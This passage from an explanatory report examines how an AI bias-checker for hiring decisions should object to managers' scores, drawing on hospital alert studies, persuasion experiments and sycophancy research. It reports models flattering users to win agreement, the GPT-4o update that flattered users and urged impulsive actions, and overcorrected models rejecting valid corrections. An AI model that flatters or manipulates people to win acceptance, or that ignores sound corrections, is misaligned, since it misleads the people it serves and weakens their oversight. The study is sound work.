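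People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the plans unchanged, compared with 46% for the others. They accepted more of the good plans, 76% against 61%, but also more of the faulty ones, 52% against 39%. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading a plan before evaluating it, while the others spent 81. They were also more satisfied. People were more likely to miss a mistake in the parts of a plan that the questions had covered, accepting 60% of plans with a mistake there and 43% of plans with a mistake elsewhere.

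Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering questions makes people feel understood, so they check less. A bias-checker could accidentally have the same effect. It might ask the manager how much references should count and later object that applicant 143's references deserved a higher score. The manager might then assume the objection reflects their own priorities and accept it without reopening the file.

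A bias-checker that asks "How does the two-year gap bear on this job?" is asking the decision-maker to defend the score, rather than collecting preferences before making a recommendation. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which questions designed to make people reason helped them spot flawed claims. They didn't test such questions themselves, so their results are a reason to choose questions carefully rather than to avoid them.

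### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also choose when to show the AI's view. They use the term cognitive forcing for steps that make people think before they accept a machine's suggestion. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such steps with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. But people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. Jones and colleagues found that such people were also best at resisting a model's arguments.

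A bias-checker comments only after the manager has typed a score and a reason, so the manager has to make a judgment before seeing the AI's response. In Wilson and colleagues' study, the AI's recommendations appeared beside the résumés, which may be part of why participants copied them so closely.

However, people who decide before seeing the AI's objection can still give up a correct decision. The students who gave up correct answers had also committed to them beforehand, with high confidence. The risk arises when the manager has read the objection and must choose whether to give way.

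The company can add a forcing step when a manager accepts an objection. Under most of the responses considered so far, a manager who overrides an objection has to write a reason or face a second reviewer, while one who accepts it only has to click once. This gives a tired manager an incentive to agree. Asking for one line in both cases, such as which fact in the file changed the manager's mind, would remove some of that incentive and make false alarms harder to accept without thinking. It would also add to the manager's work, and the experiment on ingredients suggests that the manager would dislike it.

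### Persuasive power as a reason for restraint

A checker may soon be able to win almost any argument with a manager if it tries. Jones and colleagues cite studies in which language models influenced political opinions as effectively as political consultants and expert debaters. In their own last experiment, a language model got people to agree with its assigned answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. The humans won 65% of final disagreements when arguing for the truth but only 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The model won 78% and 63%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

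These results seem to conflict with research on which kind of adviser people prefer. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect". One explanation is that people often say they prefer human advice but respond to the arguments when they are in a conversation. Jones and colleagues didn't tell participants what kind of adviser they had. Of those who talked to the model, 94% correctly guessed that it was an AI, but it still persuaded most of them.

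An employer might not want a checker to use every method that persuades. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. If the company rewarded a checker for getting its objections accepted, the checker might learn to praise the manager's judgment before asking for a higher score. It might also learn to tailor its arguments to what each manager already cares about, as in the study by Yang, Kagawa and Baba.

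A model can change someone's mind within minutes, so keeping exchanges short isn't enough to protect the manager from a misleading argument. Jones and colleagues limited each conversation to five minutes, and conversations in the first experiment lasted just over one minute on average.

The assistant should state its evidence, including any evidence against its position, such as applicant 61's score of 8. It should then answer questions and stop. The company should judge the assistant by whether the resulting scores are right, rather than by how often the manager accepts its objections. A rising acceptance rate could mean that the objections have improved or that the manager has stopped resisting.

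### What this means for the four views

The experiments provide a new argument for the first view, that the assistant should advise once and then defer. Supporters usually worry that a forceful assistant will annoy the manager, but it may also talk the manager out of a fair score. At the freight company, deferring to the manager's overrides still looks reasonable if the manager accepts 81% of correct objections and 48% of false ones. About 65% of the remaining overrides are then appropriate, which is more than the half required by the earlier test. If the manager accepts 89% of both, only 40% are appropriate, and the argument for deferring fails.

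An assistant that always argues the other side does worst. A fluent model would build the best possible case against the 172 fair scores as well as the 28 unfair ones. At revision rates of 81% for unfair scores and 48% for fair ones, the manager would correct 23 scores and spoil 83. A manager who learned to discount routine objections would spoil fewer fair scores but also correct fewer unfair ones.

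For the third view, the evidence strengthens the case for a second reviewer and changes which files the reviewer should see. The model can't have persuaded a colleague who scores the file without reading its objection. But the escalation policies described earlier send the reviewer only the files where the manager overrode the model, so a manager who accepts too many false alarms would rarely trigger a review. The reviewer should also score a random sample of the files where the manager accepted the model's objection.

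The fourth view has modest support. Gillis and colleagues' model explains why information that compares groups can correct a mistaken belief when a group-blind score can't, but their experiment is preliminary. Fair machine guidance also did no better than plain percentages at reducing unfairness. Wilson and colleagues found slight further support for the view. People who took a test of their unconscious associations before screening chose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

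Jones and colleagues' results also suggest adding the checker's performance to the manager's record. Students learned to resist a bad adviser only when they could see that it had been wrong. The company can't tell the manager how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, but it can report that an independent reviewer agreed with the checker on, say, 11 of the last 20 disputed files. This is weaker feedback than knowing the right answer, and the reviewer may share the checker's biases, but most hiring managers would never get any other evidence about when to believe the checker.

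## What hospital alerts show about frequency and force

Most of the experiments described so far were short, so they can't show what happens when a machine flags problems with the same person's decisions every working day for years. Hospital doctors have worked under those conditions. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software checks the patient's record for problems such as an allergy, a dose too high for the patient's kidneys, or a dangerous interaction with another drug. If it finds one, a warning appears. Most warnings are soft stops, which let the doctor cancel the order, change it or override the warning, and some systems also prompt the doctor for a reason. A few warnings are hard stops.

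A doctor is in much the same position as the hiring manager. Both know things that are not in the file, and both are responsible for a decision that harms someone else if it is wrong. Hospital software logs every alert and the doctor's response, so researchers have what is probably the largest record of people overriding a machine's warnings. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh over two and a half years and found that doctors overrode 95% of them.

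### How many overrides are appropriate

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also checked patients' records to judge whether each override was appropriate. The table gives the lowest and highest results for four common types of alert. These figures come from the individual studies listed in the review and in places differ from the ranges in its summary.

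| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Doctors override allergy alerts and kidney alerts at broadly similar rates, but they are nearly always right to override allergy alerts and often wrong to override kidney alerts, so the override rate alone is not enough to judge whether their overrides are correct.

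To judge an override, reviewers need criteria and access to the patient's file. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied alerts about drugs that are risky for people with weak kidneys. Six clinicians wrote the criteria, which had three steps:

1. Check six months of test results to see whether the patient's kidney function was really low, or had only dipped.
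2. Look in the record for evidence supporting the reason the prescriber gave, such as earlier prescriptions that the patient had tolerated.
3. Check whether the prescriber had already tried a substitute drug or started with the smallest dose.

Two reviewers then applied the criteria to 289 overrides and judged 85 (29%) appropriate. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

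Close agreement shows that reviewers applied the same criteria in the same way, but different criteria might give a different answer. Poly and colleagues list a second study of kidney alerts in outpatients, which covered the same three years and shared some of Cho's researchers. Prescribers overrode 78% of the alerts in both studies, but reviewers in the second judged only 12% of the overrides appropriate.

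Reviewers in the Riyadh study judged separately whether the software had followed its own rules in showing an alert and whether the doctor was right to override it. Of 307 overridden alerts, they found that 80% followed the rules and 79% were rightly overridden. An alert can therefore be correct by the rules and still deserve to be overridden. A flag on applicant 143 could also be correct but deserve overriding, if two men with similar gaps did score higher but neither needed the licence that she had let lapse. The 79% figure is rough, since a smaller pilot at the same hospitals had found 59%.

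A more recent study suggests that many overrides are postponements. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert that recommended blood pressure drugs for people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, most often because they planned to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. Even when doctors accepted the alert and used its ready-made order, they signed the order only about a third of the time. A company that counted clicks on "accept" might overestimate how many scores its checker had changed.

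### When a high override rate indicts the alerts

Suppose a hospital's software produces 1,000 alerts. Doctors override 900, and reviewers find 810 of those overrides appropriate. Doctors who obeyed every alert would have made at least 810 mistakes. Even if all 100 accepted alerts were right, only 190 of the 1,000 deserved action, so the 90% override rate results mainly from poor alerts rather than negligent doctors.

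The kidney alerts suggest the opposite. The table gives the figures per 1,000 alerts, on the assumption that the overrides Cho and colleagues reviewed were typical.

| | Example above | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overridden | 900 | 782 |
| Appropriate overrides | 810 | 230 |
| Inappropriate overrides | 90 | 552 |
| Alerts that deserved action, if every acceptance was right | 190 | 770 |

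The kidney alerts have the lower override rate but about six times as many bad overrides. With these alerts, the prescribers are mostly at fault, and giving them fewer would make things worse.

The doctors in the first example also wrongly overrode 90 of the 190 alerts that deserved action, nearly half, perhaps because so many of the other alerts were useless. A hospital would miss this if it looked only at the 90% of overrides that were appropriate.

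These reviews examined overrides but not acceptances, so they can't show how often an alert led a doctor to abandon a good prescription. The experiments on persuasion suggest that, for a bias-checker, this problem could matter at least as much as overrides.

Someone's override rate is not a good guide to their judgment either. The 25 prescribers who most often overrode kidney alerts rejected 95% of them, while others who received many alerts rejected 79%. Reviewers found 28% of the first group's overrides appropriate and 32% of the second's. A compliance office that ranked managers by how often they overrode the checker would learn little about which were unfair unless someone also reviewed a sample of the overrides.

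### Reasons that explain nothing

Requiring a reason for each override is supposed to make people think. At the Riyadh hospitals, doctors had to choose a reason from a menu. They chose "no overridden reason selected" for 38% of overrides and "physician approved override", which only restates that they overrode the alert, for another 43%. They could also type their own explanation, but they did so in fewer than one case in 200, and about two-thirds of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC".

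Plausible reasons can also mislead. Prescribers in the kidney study usually said that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but reviewers found only 32% of those overrides appropriate. Doctors and nurse practitioners gave a substantive reason for 136 (77%) of their 176 inappropriate overrides.

This is a problem for the policy of escalating only unexplained overrides. The earlier example assumed that the hiring manager would give a job-related reason for only one of six bad overrides. If managers explained 77% of their bad overrides, as these prescribers did, the second reviewer would see only one or two of the six unfair scores instead of five. The prescribers picked their reasons from a menu, though, and typing one takes a little more effort. The assistant could also check the reason against the files. If the manager writes that the job needs recent experience, the assistant can check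 whether applicants 22 and 87 had any.

### What wears people out

Doctors commonly blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a term that covers two different problems. One is overload, in which people get so many alerts at once that they can't pick out the important ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Overload requires fewer alerts, but a new design might be enough to fix desensitisation.

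Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both ideas in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians had received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. They already accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, and that rate could hardly fall further, so the clearest results concern the reminders.

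Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so general busyness doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

If extra reminders cause that 30% drop, then beyond some number per visit, adding another reduces the total that clinicians accept. The table assumes they accept 40% of reminders when there is one per visit. That puts acceptance near 20% at three per visit, close to what Ancker and colleagues observed.

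| Reminders per visit | Chance of accepting each one | Reminders accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 20% | 59 |
| 4 | 14% | 55 |
| 5 | 10% | 48 |

The fourth reminder does more harm than good here, even if it is correct. But the study compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, so the exact turning point is uncertain. Even so, a bias-checker should raise only its best point about a file.

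Repeating a rejected reminder usually failed. After clinicians overrode a reminder, they overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient. For drug alerts, the figure was 99.9%. This supports the first view's rule of objecting only once to each decision.

The evidence for desensitisation is weaker. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. Patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. People may still tire of some alerts, though. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

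Relevance and timing also seem to matter. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Some reported little fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A lack of complaints is therefore not good evidence to an employer that managers are reading the flags.

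### Ranking alerts by severity

Cutting the number of alerts may help less than making the important ones look different. An example comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which replaced its records system in 2015. The old system blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, required a reason for overriding moderately dangerous ones, and showed the rest as notes that didn't interrupt. The new one interrupted doctors for all three levels, showed the alerts together just before the doctor signed the orders, and let the doctor dismiss them all with one click.

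Interruptions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, and acceptance fell from 31% to 6%. The additional alerts were often less important, but that can't fully explain the drop, because doctors also accepted a smaller share of alerts about the same drug pairs. For one common pair, acceptance fell from 30% to 9%.

The hospital then switched off the least serious alerts, which halved the interruptions. Acceptance of the most serious alerts rose only from 9% to 13%. So the number of alerts had some effect, but the loss of clear tiers and the change in timing probably reduced acceptance more. By the time doctors were ready to sign, they had already done most of the work of ordering the drug.

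An earlier comparison supports this. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, examined 71,350 alerts at two hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital that displayed them differently according to severity, compared with 10% at the hospital that did not.

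Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the hospital without, but the 100% reflects a hard stop that doctors could not override. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence because doctors could override them at both hospitals. They accepted 29% with tiers and 10% without. With only two hospitals, other differences between them could account for some of the gap. The figures also don't show how many of the accepted alerts were right, so higher compliance may not mean better prescribing.

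Tiers would let the assistant put a mild query about an 8 that might be a 7 in the margin, and interrupt the hiring manager only for an objection that could decide whether someone gets an interview. The assistant would repeat Boston's mistake if it showed all 40 flags in one list at the end of the day with a button to dismiss them all.

### The trial of a nearly hard stop

A randomised trial in Philadelphia tested a much more forceful alert. Patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with the common antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians continued to do so.

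In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a trial in which they and their colleagues tried something stronger. They randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians, mostly junior doctors, to two groups. The control group continued to get phone calls. In the other group, when a clinician ordered one of the two drugs for a patient already taking the other, the computer blocked the order and showed a window stating that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic.

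The researchers called this a nearly hard stop because clinicians could get around it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the second route only seven times.

The university's ethics board was at first so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether denying it to the control group was ethical. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for problems every month. They looked for delays in giving the antibiotic to patients who needed it, and for patients whose warfarin was stopped by accident.

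The trial began in August 2006. The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded successfully to 111 of 194 alerts, or 57%. In the control group, the software recorded 148 orders that would have triggered an alert but didn't show one, and 20 of those orders, or 13.5%, had a successful response. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though a difference remained at the end.

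After about six months, the ethics board stopped the trial because of four patients in the alert group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others got their warfarin late, one by a day and one by three days. The researchers found no infection or clot in these patients that the delays could have caused, but the board considered the risk serious enough to make continuing unethical. At the start of the trial, it had seemed that withholding the alert might be unethical.

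The trial counted an alert as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, "the intervention worked," as Brian Strom said in Penn Medicine's announcement of the results. But the measure was flawed, because a clinician who gave up on an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed would also have counted as a success.

The alert stopped about 85 more orders than expected from the control group's rate, so there was roughly one harmful delay for every 21 extra orders stopped. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. That depends on how many patients would otherwise have bled, which the trial did not measure.

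The trial shows a danger of blocking decisions, but it isn't a case against alerts in general. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing, though the Philadelphia trial was one of the exceptions on patient harm. Strom told HCPLive that he still saw a place for hard stops, used very sparingly where no exception makes sense, such as when a doctor prescribes a pregnant woman an acne drug that causes birth defects.

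Few hiring decisions are that clear. A block on applicant 143's score would have to allow for good reasons that its designers did not foresee, which the Philadelphia alert did not do well enough. Delay does less harm in hiring, since nobody is physically injured if invitations go out a day late. But a company would notice the harm only if it looked for it, as the researchers did every month. It should record how long each block lasts and whether any applicant took another job while waiting.

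### Making everyone answer the same questions

A hard stop can also apply to a step in the process without restricting the decision itself. Hospitals have used this kind of stop to prevent blood clots, a common and sometimes fatal complication of a hospital stay. Drugs and compression devices reduce the risk, but doctors don't always prescribe them to patients who need them.

At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, doctors had to use a software tool to complete a checklist of each patient's risk factors and any reasons to avoid blood thinners. The software then recommended a treatment. After the tool was introduced, the gap between Black and white trauma patients in how often doctors prescribed the best treatment fell from 13.5 percentage points to 1. Among patients on general medical wards, it fell from 7.8 points to 3.8. Treatment improved for both groups, and a gap between male and female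 trauma patients closed in a similar way.

Nobody had told the doctors they were biased. In *Using electronic health record system triggers to target delivery*, Owodunni, Haut and colleagues (2020) call the result an unintended "halo effect" of improving care for everyone. This may be because the checklist left less room for impressions. A doctor who has just ticked "recent surgery" and "previous clot" has a clear reason to treat the patient, whoever the patient is.

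The evidence is limited because it compares patients before and after the tool was introduced, without a comparison hospital that didn't have it, so other changes may have helped. Half of the original gap on the medical wards remained, although what remained was not statistically significant. Large gaps are also impossible when almost everyone gets the right treatment.

The tool also fixed only the prescribing stage. The Johns Hopkins team later found that nurses did not reliably give the doses doctors had prescribed, and that this also differed by race, mainly because patients refused them. A freight company that made its shortlist fair could similarly find that the gap reappears at the interviews.

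A larger study tested whether making a similar checklist mandatory mattered. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support with Mandatory versus Voluntary Venous Thromboembolism Risk* (Bahl, Moote and colleagues, 2024) followed 223,405 patients as the University of Michigan's hospitals switched the checklist from voluntary to mandatory, back to voluntary and then to mandatory again. While it was mandatory, doctors had to assess each patient's risk, but they could still reject the treatment the software recommended.

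| Period | Risk assessment | Clots in hospital | Clots within 90 days of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | Voluntary | 0.55% | 0.56% |
| 2009–14 | Mandatory | 0.33% | 0.59% |
| 2014–15 | Voluntary | 0.41% | 0.72% |
| 2015–16 | Mandatory | 0.27% | 0.80% |

When the assessment first became mandatory, the share of patients with orders for the recommended treatment jumped by about 11 percentage points. It fell by about as much when the assessment became voluntary again, though the hospitals also changed their records software at that time. When the assessment became mandatory a second time, prescribing changed little at first. Clots in hospital were less common in both mandatory periods, but clots after discharge rose throughout, since the tool mostly applied to treatment in hospital.

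The risk level doctors recorded in the checklist matched the one in the hospital's own data only about half the time, and was usually too low when the two differed. Compulsory questions can evidently help even when people answer them carelessly, but better answers would presumably have helped more.

People may also be biased in choosing when to use a voluntary tool. Richardson, McGinn and Jones (2019) reported on a large randomised trial of a tool meant to reduce unnecessary antibiotics. Doctors used it more often with Black patients than with others, although white patients were already more likely to get antibiotics. A hiring manager who could choose which files to check might likewise consult the assistant about some kinds of applicant and rely on instinct for the rest.

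Other studies give weaker support for the link between decision tools and smaller gaps. *Differences in Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Roberts, Marino and colleagues, 2023) found race and sex gaps in preventive heart care across 576 small practices. In practices that used decision tools, the gaps were small and not statistically significant. But practices that buy such tools may be better run in other ways.

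*Elimination of a Threefold Racial Disparity in Aspirin Recommendation* (Wong, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) compared the advice pregnant patients received before and after a tool was introduced. The two periods were four years apart, so many other things could have changed between them.

The freight company's equivalent would be a short form that the manager has to complete before giving any score. The manager might have to record whether the applicant has the required software experience, whether the references are good, and whether anything in the file rules the applicant out. At 30 seconds a file, all 200 would take an hour and 40 minutes. The manager could still give applicant 143 a 5, but only after recording that she met the requirements. Like routine opposition, the form avoids accusing the manager, but it doesn't require the checker to argue against fair scores. It can't help if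 the questions themselves are unfair, as a question about career gaps might be.

### Filters that learn from the user

Some hospitals are trying to reduce alerts with machine learning. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes filters that learn how each prescriber responds to alerts and then hold some back. The review reports that the filters have proved feasible in single-hospital studies, but this is far from showing that they make patients safer.

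The prescribers who rejected 95% of their kidney alerts were wrong about 72% of the time. If a filter of this kind learned from their clicks, it would hide the alerts from the people who most needed them, and the override rate would improve. For a bias-checker, it would be safer to train the filter on reviewers' judgments of past flags, so that it drops incorrect flags rather than unwelcome ones.

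### Where hiring differs

Doctors can usually check an alert against guidelines that list safe doses and dangerous combinations. Experts disagree about many of the less serious interactions but agree about the worst. There is no guideline for how many points to deduct for a two-year gap. Reviewers of fairness flags would probably agree with each other less than reviewers of drug alerts do, so a company would have to write its criteria before it could measure how many overrides were appropriate.

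Doctors can also find out sooner than the manager whether they were wrong. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons for overriding a drug alert, and it is often a good one, because a blood test in a few days can show whether the drug is harming the patient. The manager can't monitor an applicant after rejecting her. The nearest equivalent is to interview her first, or at least phone her to ask about the gap. When the manager and the assistant disagree about a borderline score, a ten-minute call might settle more than further argument would.

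The number of alerts also differs. The New York clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. A manager who gets 40 flags in one hiring round may never become as fatigued as those clinicians, but an assistant that argued against all 200 scores in every round would bring the manager closer to that point.

The last difference is that a fairness flag can feel like an accusation, whereas a drug alert rarely does because it suggests only that a doctor has overlooked something. The hospital figures can't show how managers would react to feeling accused.

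One hospital alert concerns fairness directly. In one analysis, Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found that 67% of white patients were admitted to the specialist cardiology service, compared with 53% of Black and Latino patients. The others went to general medicine. The group then added a message to the patient's record that reminds doctors of the unequal access and suggests cardiology unless there is a medical reason for general medicine. The message appeared 210 times in two years. It describes a pattern across the hospital without mentioning the doctor's own motives, and a flag on applicant 143 could do the same.

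## Training a model to object when it should

Hospital alerts follow rules that their designers can read and edit, but a language model's readiness to disagree comes from its training, which often leaves it too agreeable. Teaching it to disagree can make it contradict the hiring manager whatever the manager says.

### How approval turns into agreement

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. It first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns to imitate examples of good replies. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the developers adjust the chatbot to earn higher rewards.

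Suppose a manager gives an applicant an unfair score of 5 and asks a chatbot whether it seems right, and raters prefer a reply that agrees over one that corrects the manager 60% of the time. A standard reward model turns this preference into a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.41β), where β measures how strongly training favors higher reward. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training would agree 39% of the time at β = 1 and 68% at β = 4.

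Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that gentle training increases sycophancy when agreeing with a false belief earns more reward on average than correcting it. They then tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the reward models favoured agreement for 30–40% of the prompts. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), optimising a model for a judge that rewarded agreement raised its error rate on a set of trivia questions from 3.1% to 37.7%.

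OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back three days later because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

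OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. A freight company that trained its checker on managers' ratings could make the same mistake, because the managers would be happy with a checker that agreed with them.

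Ratings may not be the main cause, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test of whether models protect a user's self-image, most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning, which raised scores from 41–53% to about 75–84%.

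*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement over causes to measurement. A model may change its answer because the user's claim influenced it strongly or because it held the answer weakly to begin with, and later training mostly affects how firmly it holds answers. These findings don't rule out OpenAI's explanation, since a new reward can make an already agreeable model more agreeable. But an employer that kept managers' ratings out of the training would also need to check the example replies.

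### The opposite failure

A model that has learned to distrust users may keep objecting to applicant 143's score even after the manager gives a good reason for it, such as the lapsed licence.

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly. A user tentatively suggested the right answer to each question. Models trained on examples of disagreeing with mistaken users accepted only 27–47% of these corrections, while models simply told to think step by step accepted 61–75%.

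Newer models show a similar trade-off. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models an answer that conflicted with their own and was right half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% and 98% of the time. Opus was less sycophantic than Sonnet, but it also made less use of good evidence. Instructions to avoid sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they reduced adoption of answers from both the user and the trustworthy source.

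The researchers think the two behaviours are linked because sycophancy is partly a general tendency to update on whatever is in the conversation. In a separate test, models followed a user's false claim about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer, so hiding the checker's assessment from the manager would probably not make the checker less sycophantic.

Adjusting a model's internal activity to suppress sycophancy can have the same side effect. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), such an adjustment reduced a model's agreement with correct statements by 30% when questions were neutrally worded, even though the model was hardly sycophantic on those questions to begin with.

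The trade-off may be smaller when a model can reason at greater length. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged small models' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model, limited to 96 tokens (words or parts of words), corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A checker should probably work through the manager's reply before deciding whether to withdraw an objection. However, Beigi and colleagues found that telling older models to think step by step often made them more sycophantic.

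### Making the user's opinion uninformative

One way to reduce sycophancy is to train a model on questions with known answers, each paired with an opinion unrelated to which answer is right. The model can't do well by agreeing with the opinion, so it has to judge the question itself. Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed this in 2023, using synthetic examples that are easy to produce in large numbers.

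Training has had modest results. The three models that Beigi and colleagues tested were right 48–57% of the time when users asserted nothing, but only 7–12% of the time when users asserted a wrong answer. Training on Wei's data raised the lower range to 20–24%. The same training produced the models that rejected most valid corrections.

That side effect makes sense, because a model trained on data in which users' opinions are always worthless does best by ignoring them. The hiring manager's opinions are worth something, since 172 of the 200 scores are fair and the manager knows things that the assistant doesn't. In a better dataset, the manager's reasons would help predict whether a score is fair, but the manager's confidence would not. "I'm certain about this one" would appear equally often beside fair and unfair scores, while "she needs a current licence" would appear mostly where the job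 required one.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

Developers can also train a model on pairs of cases that are identical except for one detail. For a bias-checker, some pairs should lead to the same response and others to different ones:

- The manager gives applicant 143 a 5 in both versions, but sounds annoyed in one. The checker should respond the same way to both.
- The manager gives her a 5 in both versions. In one, men with the same record and gap get 7s, and in the other they get 5s. The checker should object to unequal treatment only in the first.

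Published work mostly concerns the first kind of pair. In consistency training, a model answers a question without an irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion, and then learns to give the same answer when the cue is present. The training target is the model's own first answer, so nobody has to label the correct one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues found that this made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic (*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, 2025).

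Consistency training can only make a model consistent with itself. If the checker marks down women with career gaps when nobody has expressed an opinion, the training will teach it to do so in every conversation. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani showing that the method can worsen faults a model already has. According to *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), the method also makes a model follow cues less without teaching it which ones deserve attention.

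The second kind of pair could teach that distinction, because the checker earns a reward only by detecting the detail that makes a score unfair. These pairs need labels, which their writers can supply. The set would also need pairs in which women are treated better than men, or the checker might learn to object whenever a woman scores lower.

Comparing two versions of a case can reduce sycophancy even without further training. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This reduced sycophancy to nearly zero in six models, which still responded to real evidence. Telling models not to be sycophantic worked less well and sometimes backfired. A checker could consider how it would have assessed applicant 143's file if the manager had given her an 8.

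### Training in both directions

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to resist bad arguments and accept good ones. They produced the training data by having two small models debate trivia questions:

1. At each turn, a model wrote several replies, some stubborn and some accommodating, and the debate branched from each one.
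2. Each reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus a point for every correct answer later in its branch.
3. The researchers paired replies from the same point in the debate and trained larger and smaller models to prefer the one with the higher score.
4. They kept equal numbers of examples in which the better reply resisted and in which it gave way.

They then tested the models on debates in which half the arguments were misleading and half were valid corrections. The table gives the results for the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B.

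| Training | Right after a misleading argument | Right after a valid correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

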